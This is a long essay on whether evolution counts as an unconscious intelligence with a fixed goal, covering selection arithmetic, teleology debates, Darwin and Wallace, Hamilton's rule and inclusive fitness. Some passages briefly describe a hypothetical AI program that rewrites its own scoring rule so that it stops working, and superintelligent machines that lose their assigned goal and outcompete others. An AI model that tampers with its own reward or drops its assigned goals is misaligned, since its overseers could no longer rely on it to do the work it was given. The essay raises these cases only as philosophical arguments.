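# Is evolution an intelligence with a fixed goal?

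## What does natural selection do, and what would count as its having a goal?

Evolution is heritable change in populations of living things over generations. In more than three billion years it has produced eyes, wings and brains, which look like solutions to problems. Some people therefore describe evolution as an intelligence without consciousness that has always pursued one goal, survival. Critics reply that evolution consists of a great many local changes and that nothing directs them toward a common goal. Part of the dispute depends on which meaning of "goal" a speaker has in mind.

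### Variation, heredity and reproduction

Members of a species differ from one another, and parents pass some of these differences to their offspring, mainly through genes, the units of hereditary information in DNA. A gene can exist in alternative forms, called alleles. Organisms with different traits also leave, on average, different numbers of offspring, so the heritable traits of those that leave more tend to become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives one of Charles Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which also have long legs.

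The biologist Richard Lewontin summarized Darwin's argument as variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and inheritance. Mark Ridley's textbook version, which Godfrey-Smith (2007) quotes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, also explicitly requires that the entities reproduce. Philosophers have found awkward cases for most such lists, but the core idea is stable enough. Natural selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Darwin took the name from the work of breeders, which is a little misleading because nobody in the wild has the breeder's role of picking which animals mate.

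One step of the process needs only arithmetic. Imagine 1,000 organisms that reproduce without sex and die after breeding. A hundred of them, 10%, carry some variant. The carriers leave 1.1 offspring each on average and the other 900 leave 1.0. The next generation contains 110 carriers and 900 others, 1,010 in all, so the variant's share is 110/1,010, about 10.9%. In general, if p is the variant's present share, w₁ its fitness (the expected number of offspring) and w₂ the fitness of everything else, its share in the next generation is

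p′ = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂)

The denominator is the population's mean fitness, here 1.01. If the two fitnesses stay fixed, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 10% every generation. The variant then makes up about half the population after 23 generations and more than 99% after 72.

Every quantity on the right-hand side describes the present: how common the variant is and how fast each type reproduces. The formula has no term for a future state that the population might reach or for the good of the population. Suppose the carriers owe their extra offspring to a food plant that will die out in 80 generations. The variant spreads exactly as before, and by the time the plant disappears, almost every organism depends on it. Ayala (1970) makes the general point in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* that challenges a population has yet to meet cannot affect which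 of its members reproduce best today. Most of the species that once lived have died out without descendants.

Although each step is blind, a series of steps can produce combinations that would almost never arise by chance alone. Ayala illustrates this with gut bacteria that need the nutrient histidine to grow and are killed by the antibiotic streptomycin. Mutations, random changes in the hereditary material, make about one cell in 100 million resistant to the antibiotic. A culture of two to three billion cells therefore holds twenty or thirty resistant ones before the experimenter adds the drug. Only those cells survive it, and within hours their descendants number in the billions. About four in 100 million of these can also grow without histidine, again because of mutation. When the experimenter moves the cells to a plate that has streptomycin but no histidine, about a hundred of them start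 colonies. The chance that any one cell in the original culture had both mutations was about four in ten million billion. Selection made the double mutant likely by multiplying the cells with the first mutation before the second had to occur.

Mutations are random in the sense that they occur regardless of what the organism needs, so the ones here did not arise in response to the antibiotic. Most new mutations are harmful.

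Natural selection is also only one part of evolution, so knowing what it tends to do is not enough to predict what evolution will do. Ayala lists four processes that change the genetic make-up of a population: mutation, migration, chance fluctuation and natural selection. Biologists call the chance fluctuation genetic drift. It affects every real population, and it is stronger in smaller ones. In the earlier example of a variant with a 10% advantage, if only ten organisms make up the next generation, each has a 10.9% chance of being a carrier. The chance that none of them carries the better variant, and that it therefore vanishes in a single generation, is 0.891^10, or roughly 32%.

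Differences in reproduction can also keep a population as it is. Some plant species have two forms of flower, which promotes crossing between plants, and Darwin used his theory to explain why both forms persist. Some philosophers therefore apply the term "natural selection" to steady populations as well as changing ones.

### Four things a goal could be

A homing torpedo is a useful test case because people writing about purpose have argued about it since 1943, and because four different things in a single run could be called the torpedo's goal.

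The naval officer who fires the weapon wants to sink a particular ship, and has that intention before the ship sinks. This is the everyday meaning of "goal". The intention comes before the action and causes it, so the account doesn't require a future event to cause an earlier one. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, reviews this account and its rivals in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the account could not cover cases such as a tadpole's growth into a frog, where nothing in the tadpole resembles a desire.

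Behaviour is also weak evidence of a represented goal. Portia spiders scan the ground and then make long detours during which they lose sight of their prey, which looks like planning. But experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, and that this rule is enough to produce the route. Cases like this are a problem for anyone who infers a mind behind evolution from its clever results. However, a represented goal need not be conscious. Okasha notes that cognitive scientists speak of unconscious representations inside organisms, so someone who believes in an unconscious evolutionary intelligence could still look for a represented goal, but would have to say where in the process it is.

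A goal might instead be an endpoint that a program specifies. The torpedo may carry instructions that set its target and when its run ends. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defended this account for living things in a 1988 book, excerpted in Junger's *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (1993). For Mayr, a bird that starts its migration acts purposefully because its genes and learning have given it a program for doing so. A stone that falls down a well also reaches an endpoint, but only because gravity pulls it down and the bottom of the well stops it. Mayr made the same distinction about torpedoes. The steering mechanism improves the aim, but the officer who releases the torpedo decides which ship to target. He concluded that individuals can act purposefully but historical processes cannot, and that natural selection is "definitely not" purposive.

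That conclusion depends on the idea of a genetic program, which now looks doubtful. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but hardly seems to aim at anything. Nagel also objected that nobody can observe the program, but Okasha rightly finds this unconvincing, because how people recognise a goal is a separate question from what makes it a goal. Okasha's own worry is that genes switch on and off in response to their surroundings, and the genome looks less like a fixed list of instructions than Mayr supposed. These criticisms still leave intact Mayr's underlying requirement that something inside the system should specify the endpoint before the system reaches it.

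Other theorists looked at how the torpedo moves rather than at what is inside it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" but denied this of a clock, which runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition. They thought the essential feature was negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls the next movement. The idea grew out of wartime engineering. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried, without much success, to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

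Gerd Sommerhoff and Nagel turned this approach into a general test with two parts, which *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) also illustrates with the torpedo. A system is goal-directed if it has both plasticity and persistence. The torpedo has plasticity because it can find a course to the ship from many starting points, and persistence because it corrects its course when a current pushes it away. Nagel's standard biological example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove more or less water and the muscles release more or less as the level shifts. The test doesn't require a mind, and McShea argues that evolving lineages can pass it when something outside them, such as their local ecology, guides them.

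But a marble in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim and returns there after a nudge. Nagel tried to exclude it by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau responds with a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. Two independent variables govern this pendulum, but it still has no goal. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent doesn't solve the problem, because gravity and magnetism both pull back a steel bob hung over a magnet. Requiring those forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the state of the blood. Bedau concludes that no value-free description of this sort will work. Even without accepting that conclusion,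 we learn less from evolution passing a test if other systems can pass it easily.

When something fails to reach its goal, its movement alone also does not always reveal what the goal was. A salmon can swim for a home stream that has dried up, and a torpedo can run until its fuel is gone.

Finally, a goal can be a quantity that a process increases as far as it can. Suppose the torpedo's mechanism only steers it towards louder engine noise. The noise at its nose will then get louder until it hits something, whether a ship or a noisy decoy, and we can describe the torpedo as maximising loudness without mentioning a ship. Unlike the endpoint in a program, the state that maximises the quantity doesn't have to be specified in advance.

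Ayala comes closest to this meaning when he calls reproductive fitness the "end result or goal" of natural selection. In the same paper he denies that evolution heads towards any particular kind of organism, and says the final result for a species may be extinction. Mayr and Ayala therefore disagree less about biology than about how much a process must do to count as having a goal. In the numerical example, mean fitness does rise, from 1.0100 to about 1.0109 in one generation, and it keeps climbing towards 1.1. But it rises because the example holds each type's number of offspring fixed. If the carriers did worse as they became common, mean fitness might not keep rising.

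### The torpedo and the factory

Biologists wanted to talk about the purposes of organisms without suggesting that the future causes the past or that somebody planned the history of life. The old word for explanation by purposes, "teleology", carried both suggestions. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed "teleonomic" to describe systems directed towards an end. A biologist could then say that a salmon swims upriver to reach its home stream without implying either. Pittendrigh claimed to have invented the word, though Hennig points to a very similar use some twenty years earlier. Mayr soon narrowed teleonomy to processes that run on a program. Ayala doubted that a new word would settle much, since people would still have to explain what they meant by it. His other reason was that many took it to cover only self-regulating systems, which excludes the human hand even though the hand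 serves an end, grasping.

Teleonomy was useful because it distinguished organisms, which could have goals of a kind, from evolution, which could not. Okasha makes the same distinction in terms of agents, which are things that act for their own ends. According to the philosopher Robert Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha separates two ways of thinking. One is to treat the products of natural selection as agents, as when a biologist explains a cactus's spines as its strategy for keeping animals from eating it. The other is to treat natural selection itself as an agent. Okasha thinks the first is often justified, provided that the organism's traits serve one overall goal, but that the second often goes too far and causes confusion.

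It is easy to confuse a product's purpose with a purpose in the process that made it. A torpedo homes on ships because its designers wanted it to, so in that case the product's purpose does reflect a purpose in the process. A bacterium that swims towards food also behaves as if it had a goal, but nobody designed it. It swims towards food because bacteria that did so left more descendants. That organisms struggle to stay alive is therefore not, by itself, evidence that evolution is trying to keep them alive. Whether evolution has a fixed goal depends on the process that produces organisms.

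A thing can have a goal in some of these senses without being intelligent. People who call something intelligent often mean that it can solve problems, finding a way to an outcome when the way is not obvious, or that it can learn, so that the results of earlier attempts change what it does later. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's experiments on rats, which Okasha describes, show how strict a test of learning can be. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it has only a habit. Dickinson also asks whether the rat can notice that a different action now brings the reward.

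The third ability is looking ahead. Rosenblueth and his co-authors distinguished it from mere pursuit by comparing a single-celled amoeba with a cat. The amoeba follows the source it reacts to but shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will be next. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. They also ranked such predictions by difficulty. Throwing a stone at a moving target is harder than the chase because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target.

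## Why do some people say that evolution is an intelligence that aims at survival?

The case for calling evolution an intelligence rests on problem-solving. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence is success at finding means to an end.
2. Such success does not require consciousness.
3. Evolution has found means of great ingenuity.
4. All of these means serve one end, survival.
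5. That end has stayed the same for billions of years, while almost everything else about living things has changed.

If all five are true, evolution is an intelligence without consciousness, and survival is its fixed goal.

The argument draws on several texts, none of which contains all of it. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) defines intelligence as the ability to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of affairs. It also claims that whatever evolves has an implicit utility function, and that this always comes down to persistence. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) supplies the premise that a process could be intelligent without being conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view for decades.

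Hardly anyone disputes that adaptations are ingenious. Darwin told the American botanist Asa Gray, in a letter of 5 September 1857, that adaptations were the facts that had kept him orthodox longest. He mentioned the woodpecker, whose feet, tail, beak and tongue suit it to climbing trees and catching insects, and the mistletoe, which needs insects to carry its pollen and birds to carry its seeds.

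None of these writers says outright that evolution is an intelligence that aims at survival. Erden comes closest but declines to judge. Menezes says that evolution produces intelligent beings and does not call natural evolution itself intelligent, but his definitions nearly commit him to that view. If intelligence is the ability to maximise a utility function, and evolution has such a function and tends to increase it, then evolution is intelligent by definition.

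Someone who makes this argument can accept that every step of natural selection is blind, because the argument depends only on whether the process finds solutions, as it did with Ayala's bacteria. The claim that the goal never changes is also somewhat plausible. A bacterium and a whale live in completely different ways, but all of their ancestors reproduced.

### Darwin's metaphor and Wallace's complaint

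Two years before he published *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin used an image much like that of a fixed goal in a summary of his theory, which he enclosed with his letter to Gray. The summary began with animal breeders, who could make the wool of one sheep good for carpets and that of another good for cloth by choosing which animals to breed from. Darwin then asked Gray to imagine a being that could study an animal's whole internal organisation, was never capricious, and went on "selecting for one end during millions of generations". He wrote that natural selection was "such an unerring power", but that it selected "exclusively for the good of each organic being". The two descriptions don't quite match, because a breeder with one end shapes the whole flock for a single purpose, whereas what is good for one organism may be bad for its neighbour.

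Gray's reply is lost, but according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, he objected that Darwin was using the term "natural selection" as if it named an agent. Darwin answered that he used it much as geologists use "denudation" for the wearing away of land, and that without it he would have to keep writing out a long formula about the preservation of slight, useful variations.

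The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who worked out natural selection independently of Darwin, explained it without anything that chooses. His essay *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type* (1858) starts from the struggle to find food and avoid enemies. Any variety with "slightly increased powers of preserving existence" must in time outnumber the others. If a drought comes, the weakest variety dies out first and the parent species may follow. The superior variety then spreads when conditions improve.

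Wallace compared natural selection to the governor of a steam engine, which corrects irregularities almost before anyone could notice them. A governor is a machine, but it works by negative feedback, which Rosenblueth and his colleagues later took to be the essential feature of purposeful behaviour. The fact that no one chooses which organisms survive therefore doesn't settle whether natural selection has a goal.

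In the first edition of the *Origin*, in 1859, Darwin wrote that natural selection was "daily and hourly scrutinising, throughout the world, every variation, even the slightest". In 1860 he softened "It may be said" in that sentence to "It may metaphorically be said", according to Darwin Online's comparison of editions. The term "natural selection" still confused readers such as the physician Henry Holland, who complained that it could mean a necessity, an accident, an instinct or an act of will.

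Darwin defended the term "natural selection" in the third edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1861). He admitted that it was a misnomer if taken literally. But he pointed out that nobody objected when chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although an acid doesn't elect the base it combines with, or when an author wrote that gravity ruled the planets. He used "Nature" to mean only "the aggregate action and product of many natural laws". He considered the objections superficial and expected people to forget them once they knew the term better.

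Wallace wrote to Darwin on 2 July 1866 that intelligent people kept mistakenly thinking natural selection needed an intelligence to guide it. An anonymous reviewer had just accused Darwin of something like blindness for not seeing that it needs the constant watching of an intelligent "chooser". Wallace had also read, in a review of a book by the French philosopher Paul Janet, that Janet thought selection needed thought and direction. Wallace blamed the mistake on Darwin's comparisons with breeding and his habit of writing about nature as a person.

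Wallace proposed replacing "natural selection" with the philosopher Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", which he thought stated the facts plainly. He considered "natural selection" a metaphor, and a slightly inaccurate one, because nature exterminates the worst variations more than it picks out special ones. He also noticed that Darwin used the term sometimes for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the change that results.

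Darwin replied three days later that the point about the two senses was unanswerable. He liked Spencer's phrase but said that it couldn't be the subject of a verb, and he thought "natural selection" was too widely used to give up. In the fifth edition, of 1869, he added Spencer's phrase to the title of the chapter on natural selection and to thirteen passages. In his own copy of the first edition, Wallace crossed out "natural selection" wherever it occurred and pencilled Spencer's phrase in the margin, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*.

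Janet and the reviewer thought that a mind had to guide selection, and Darwin and Wallace rightly denied it. People who now call evolution an unconscious intelligence also deny it, since they locate the intelligence in the process itself. Darwin's comparison of selection with gravity is a harder objection for them, because they have to explain why evolution counts as an intelligence when gravity doesn't. Their best answer is probably that gravity doesn't build new solutions out of old ones. Spencer's phrase removed the suggestion of a chooser, but it put survival into the name of the theory, where readers can easily mistake it for an aim.

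### Why survival might be the only goal that lasts

Menezes gives a reason the goal would stay fixed. His paper on artificial intelligence contrasts systems that people design with systems that evolve. His example of a designed system is a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle. A solved puzzle scores 100 minus the number of moves, so a two-move solution earns 98. If the program could rewrite its own scoring rule, it could give every arrangement of the tiles an infinite score. No move could improve on that, so the program would stop working on the puzzle. Menezes expects any sufficiently clever designed system to end up this way.

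Evolved creatures can't use the same trick for long. A mutant animal that felt perfectly satisfied without eating would in effect have rewritten its scoring rule, and it would starve. Menezes points out that drives such as hunger, pain, loneliness and lust differ somewhat between individuals, but that versions which don't lead to survival and reproduction disappear. Organisms may come to want other things too, but their wants therefore remain tied to persistence.

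That is a good reason to expect some stability in the drives of organisms, but not yet a reason to attribute a goal to evolution. Menezes himself calls the goal "almost tautological", because self-copying machines that succeed go on making copies and the rest die out. If survival means only whatever the survivors did, evolution would achieve it in any possible history of life. He also assigns the goal to the species, but his explanation is about things that copy themselves, and what helps one of them multiply may not help its species survive.

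Anthony Berglas makes a related case in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a being's goals are independent of how intelligent it is. Berglas replies that every agent has the same ultimate goal, to exist. For example, he says an apple tree's genes "aim" to exist, and juicy apples are only a means to that end, because they lead people to look after the tree.

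Berglas's main thought experiment concerns several superintelligent machines that make paperclips. A random error removes that goal from one of them. It now uses no resources on paperclips, so it gradually outgrows the others and replaces them. Berglas compares any other goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a while but won't right itself after it falls. This argument for a fixed goal is stronger than Menezes's because it would apply even to a population that started with quite different goals.

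Commenters on the post objected that competition takes many generations, so the argument can at best predict where goals will end up and is little help in working out what any agent wants now. One critic mentioned suicide, celibacy and dying for strangers, and warned that stretching "survival" to cover them would make the word meaningless. Berglas answered that such behaviour is rare, and that dying to protect one's family can make sense because genes are what count. The point about genes does not explain dying for strangers.

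Another commenter asked whether a rock's goal is to exist. Berglas said no, because a rock is passive and doesn't produce offspring like itself, whereas a worm does. The answer is reasonable, but it changes the goal. A rock can easily outlast a worm, so if the worm has the goal and the rock doesn't, the goal can't simply be to go on existing.

Similar reasoning can lead to a different goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026, argues that intelligence itself is likely to win a long competition, because it is useful in nearly all surroundings, while a claw is useful only in some. The essay also argues that evolution selects for whatever works locally, such as a shell or camouflage, rather than for replication in the abstract. A reader objected that ants do extremely well by fitting their particular surroundings, and that swarms of simple,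 fast-changing agents might beat clever ones. Since arguments from competition can support existence, intelligence or antlike simplicity, competition probably doesn't fix the goal as firmly as Berglas supposes.

### From intelligent organisms to an intelligent process

Erden is less concerned with the goal than with whether the word "intelligent" fits. The argument starts from the free energy principle, a theory on which living things keep themselves in order by keeping what they observe predictable. The measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy,

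H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible observation. If a fish is certain to find itself in water, H is zero. If it is equally likely to find itself in water or on land, H is about 0.69, and the fish is in trouble. In the theory, an organism keeps H low by minimising a related quantity, free energy, which H can never exceed.

It can do so by changing its internal model of the world to match what it observes, or by acting so that its observations match the model. Over longer periods, it also gains from seeking observations it can learn from. Erden considers this combination a plausible basic definition of intelligence, and accepts that the definition blurs the line between being intelligent and being alive.

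The argument then extends this definition to evolution. Each organism keeps its own entropy low, and the entropies of independent systems add up, so living things together keep their total entropy low. Evolution governs how the living world changes, so it might count as intelligent in the same sense. Erden limits the claim to the unpredictability of what life as a whole encounters from outside, so the variety within life can still grow.

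Erden also cites mathematical work that connects natural selection with Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising beliefs given evidence. The equation for a variant's share of the next generation has the same form as Bayes' rule. The variant's present share corresponds to the initial belief, its fitness to how well that belief predicts the evidence, and mean fitness to the denominator of Bayes' rule. But the equation describes only how existing variants change in frequency, not where useful new ones come from. The computer scientist Richard Watson, among others, has studied whether evolution can learn in a richer sense.

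The argument is weakest where it moves from organisms to evolution. A fox keeps its body in order by eating rabbits, and a rabbit does so by escaping foxes. Adding up their successes doesn't show that they are solving a problem together, any more than a tournament of good chess players is a good chess player. Even if the living world as a whole behaved intelligently, evolution, the process that changes it, might not be intelligent, just as evolution need not share the purposes of the organisms it produces. Erden calls this part of the discussion speculative and leaves the judgement to the reader.

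### One goal, a fixed goal and an enforced goal

When people say that evolution pursues one fixed goal, they usually treat three claims as one: that there is a single goal, that it stays the same, and that something keeps the parts working towards it. Darwin's example of sheep breeders shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

A breeder who selects her flock for carpet wool and after ten years switches to wool for cloth has a single goal at any one time, but that goal isn't fixed. If two breeders share a flock, and one always selects for wool and the other always for meat, each has a fixed goal, but the flock as a whole isn't being bred for either. Goals described in the same words can still differ. If twenty breeders enter a show, all of them want first prize, but each wants a different person to win it. "Every organism tries to survive" is ambiguous in the same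 way, because the fox's survival and the rabbit's are different outcomes and often incompatible.

Keeping the parts to a goal also takes enforcement, a mechanism that detects or suppresses parts working against the whole. Darwin's summary for Gray mentions "rogueing", the nurserymen's word for destroying plants that depart from the type. Natural selection removes variants that leave fewer descendants than their rivals, whether or not they would have helped the species to last, so it differs from rogueing even though it can look like rogueing on a huge scale. For example, nothing stopped the spread of the variant that depended on a doomed food plant. Berglas himself describes bacteria that use energy to pass on plasmids, small rings of DNA, which helps the plasmid's genes to spread but doesn't directly benefit the bacterium.

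Menezes and Berglas argue that the pressure to persist never goes away. They mostly assume that this pressure amounts to a single goal, and neither describes a mechanism that would hold organisms or genes to it. The critics' main objection is that this mechanism is missing, and that objection would apply even if survival had mattered in every generation since life began.

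## Would the goal be survival, reproduction or something else?

People who think evolution has a goal disagree about what it is. Menezes names persistence, Berglas existence and Ayala reproductive fitness. These usually go together, since an animal has to be alive to breed, so we need cases in which they conflict to choose between them. The table lists six candidate goals, each with a case in which selection favours something else.

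| Candidate goal | What success would mean | Case in which selection favours something else |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the organism | The animal or plant stays alive | Males of some small marsupials all die after one mating season |
| Number of offspring | It leaves as many young as possible | Ant workers leave no young and die protecting the nest |
| Copies of a gene | The gene has as many copies as possible | An allele for making a toxin spreads through a shrinking population while its own copies become fewer |
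| Inclusive fitness | The organism does as much as it can for its own and its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness | A gamble that is better for every individual loses because one bad year hits everyone who takes it |
| Survival of the species | The species does not die out | Selfish behaviour spreads and leaves every member worse off |
| Persistence of life | Something on Earth remains alive | A variant outcompetes its rivals while it harms other species |

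### Animals that give up their lives

Survival of the organism is the easiest candidate to rule out. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, count about 5,000 animal species, roughly 0.5% of named species, that breed in a single bout and rarely or never live to breed again. In some dasyurids, a family of Australian marsupials, every male in a population dies at about eleven and a half months, when his first mating season ends. Testosterone starts the process. The males search for mates and copulate for long periods without eating or sleeping, while their immune systems collapse and their muscles break down. A male dies however often he has mated, so exhaustion alone doesn't explain the deaths.

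Selection can favour such a life when an adult is unlikely to survive to breed again. Suppose that one young animal in ten lives to breed, and that an adult which keeps some resources in reserve has a 50% chance of surviving to the next season. That chance is worth five young, since five young also supply half a breeding adult on average. An adult that puts everything into one season therefore has to produce more than five extra young for selection to favour it. If a dangerous migration cuts the adult's chance of survival to 5%, an average of more than half an extra young is enough.

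Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that comparisons between species support this kind of explanation for species whose females breed only once. Where only the males breed once, as in the marsupials, the cause seems to be competition between males to fertilise the same female. In both cases, selection favours an adult's survival only to the extent that it leads to more reproduction.

Number of offspring is a better candidate, but it can't explain the behavior of some ants. In the Brazilian species *Forelius pusillus*, every evening a few workers close the nest entrance from the outside and then die in the cold. The philosopher Jonathan Birch opens his review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* with this example.

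When adult workers of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* detect a pupa with a deadly fungal infection, they tear open its cocoon, then bite and disinfect the pupa, which kills it and stops the fungus from spreading. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pupa itself prompts the workers to do this. They infected some worker pupae, gave others a sham treatment, and kept each one alone or with two adult workers. Only infected pupae with workers nearby produced more of two waxy compounds on their surface. Infected pupae's immune genes became more active whether or not workers were there, so the increase in the compounds was not just a side effect of fighting the fungus.

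The researchers then put extract from signalling pupae on healthy ones, and workers opened more of their cocoons, although with worker pupae the difference barely reached statistical significance. Queen pupae did not signal. They had less need to, because their stronger immune systems reduced the infection without help. A worker produces no offspring whether it signals or not, so its own number of offspring can't explain the signal.

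### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours an act that leaves the actor with fewer offspring and another animal with more. Let C be the number of offspring the actor loses and B the number the other animal gains. An allele for helping spreads if its carriers have more offspring on average than non-carriers. Carriers always lose C offspring by helping, but if animals help their relatives, carriers are more likely than non-carriers to receive help and gain B.

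Take pairs of full siblings that would each have four offspring without any helping. To keep the genetics simple, suppose that each animal has one copy of the gene, from its mother or its father with equal chances, and that 10% of the population has the helping allele. Half the time two siblings get their copy from the same parent, and then they have the same allele. The other half of the time, the sibling's allele is a random draw from the population, and one draw in ten is the helping allele. A carrier therefore has a helpful sibling with probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and a non-carrier with probability 0.05. If helping costs one offspring and gives the sibling three, the averages are:

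carriers: 4 − 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 4.65

non-carriers: 4 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.15

The allele spreads. If the sibling gained only 1.5 offspring, the averages would be 3.825 and 4.075, and the allele would decline. In general, carriers do better when (0.55 − 0.05) × B > C. The difference in brackets is the relatedness, r, which for full siblings is a half however common the allele is. This gives Hamilton's rule:

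rB > C

Between strangers, relatedness (r) is zero because carriers and non-carriers of the gene are equally likely to meet a helper, so no benefit can make up for what the helper loses.

This calculation credits each animal with the help it receives. Hamilton saw that one can instead leave out that help and add the help the animal gives its neighbours, multiplied by relatedness, r. This second method gives the animal's inclusive fitness. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, explains that the two methods agree because, across a whole population, the help given equals the help received.

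*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) shows, for siblings, that counting both is a mistake. A helper would get credit for half of B as a receiver and half as a giver, so the condition would become B > C. That condition predicts that helping spreads when the helper loses one offspring and a sibling gains 1.5, but the figures above show that it doesn't.

### Why many biologists prefer inclusive fitness

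Wild and West argue that organisms can appear designed to maximise a quantity only if they control it and selection favours genes that increase it. An animal does not control its number of offspring when its neighbours' behaviour affects that number. Inclusive fitness includes only the effects of the animal's own behaviour, so it can meet both conditions.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, adds that inclusive fitness supplies the same standard of improvement throughout an adaptation's evolution. Birch imagines selection shaping a social behaviour in three stages. It first improves what the behaviour does for the actor, then increases what it does for relatives, and finally reduces what the actor loses by helping them. The actor's inclusive fitness improves at every stage, whereas its own reproduction falls during the second and its relatives may gain nothing from the first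 or the last.

Inclusive fitness also covers the infected ant pupa, which can't breed but has many close relatives in the nest. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* argues that the measure is also practical, because people who study behaviour mostly observe whole organisms, so a quantity that belongs to an organism is more useful to them than one that belongs to a gene.

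Inclusive fitness is still a separate goal for each organism. Wild and West compare a termite queen with a worker related to her by a half. If together they can raise f offspring, the breeder gains f in inclusive fitness and the helper gains half of f, so although the two cooperate, each would do better as the breeder. In a colony with more than a million workers, a worker's inclusive fitness is less than 0.0001% of the queen's.

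The method also has limits, because it assumes that the effects of different animals' behaviour simply add up, and that the benefit of an act depends on the actor's genes and not on the recipient's. Birch gives alarm calls as a counterexample. An animal that has just called has shown predators where it is, so it gains less from other animals' calls. Such effects become negligible when selection works on very small differences. If a mutant calls 1% more often than usual, the effect of two mutants on each other is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or one part in ten thousand. Hamilton thought that complex adaptations mostly arise through such small changes, but his critics doubt that selection is usually so weak.

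Biologists are still arguing about these foundations. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) sets out a family of rules, with simple ones nested inside more complicated ones, to cover the many ways an animal's fitness can depend on its own and others' behaviour. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure that counts all of an animal's own offspring. Wild and West reply that this measure counts some offspring twice, and that the problems it was meant to solve come from a misreading of Hamilton. Judging by the sibling example, they are right about the double counting.

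Even defenders of inclusive fitness describe it as an apparent goal. Gardner claims that organisms look designed to maximise it, which does not mean that they succeed. Birch is more doubtful, and treats the idea that organisms come close to the maximum as a hypothesis to test in each population.

### The better gamble that loses

Birch's review of Okasha also includes an example, from the economist Arthur Robson, in which selection favours the choice that is worse for every individual. An organism of type A has an equal chance of having one offspring or nine, while an organism of type B has an equal chance of having one or eight. A is the better gamble for an individual because its bad outcome is no worse, its good outcome is better, and it brings 5 offspring on average rather than 4.5.

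A single coin toss decides how all the A's do, as the weather might, so in any season they all have nine offspring or they all have one. Each B has its own toss, so in a large population about half the B's do well every season, and the type as a whole multiplies by about 4.5.

Type A multiplies its numbers by 9 in a good season and by 1 in a bad one, while type B multiplies its numbers by 4.5 in both. Growth rates multiply from season to season, so the right average for A is the geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 9, which is 3. If there are 100 of each type at the start, after one good season and one bad one there are 900 A's and 2,025 B's. After five good seasons and five bad ones, the B's outnumber the A's by about 58 to one. Relative to the B's, the A's double in a good season but drop to less than a quarter in a bad one, so they would need good seasons about 68% of the time to keep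 up.

A still outnumbers B on average across all possible sequences of seasons, because a few very lucky sequences produce enormous numbers of A's. A is therefore the fitter type if fitness means the expected number of offspring. But a population lives through only one sequence, and over a long enough time B is almost certain to win.

Birch describes the case as a conflict of interest between an organism and its genes. He compares the gene to an investor with shares in many companies who persuades several of them to move abroad, at some cost to each, so that one national crisis can't ruin them all. He also warns that this picture is largely fiction, because one allele becomes more common than another without any gene making a choice.

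### Genes, species and life as a whole

Selection can raise an allele's share of a population even while its number of copies falls, so the true goal is not to make copies of genes, as the lotteries might suggest it is. For example, some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote to it. Suppose that 100 cells in a population of 1,000 carry an allele for this. Making the toxin reduces them to 90, while the toxin reduces the other 900 to 450. The allele's share rises from 10% to about 17%, although it has ten fewer copies. Copying also would not be one goal for the whole of evolution, since one allele's share grows only when the shares of competing alleles shrink.

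Survival of the species is a weaker candidate for the goal. In an example from Gardner, an animal has more offspring if it is more selfish than its neighbours. But as selection spreads selfishness, every animal's neighbours become more selfish and average fitness falls. Gardner concludes that organisms can appear designed to maximise fitness without adaptation being for the good of the species. The persistence of all life is an even weaker candidate, because whether a variant spreads depends on how it does against its rivals in the same population.

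### Does "persistence" cover every case?

Something persists in all these cases, but it is a different thing in each. The marsupial dies but his offspring live on, the ant dies but her colony survives, and the toxin-making allele outlasts its rival. Someone who defends persistence as the fixed goal is choosing what has to persist after seeing the result. If the ants had all stayed inside and the nest had perished a week later, their extra week of life would have counted as persistence too.

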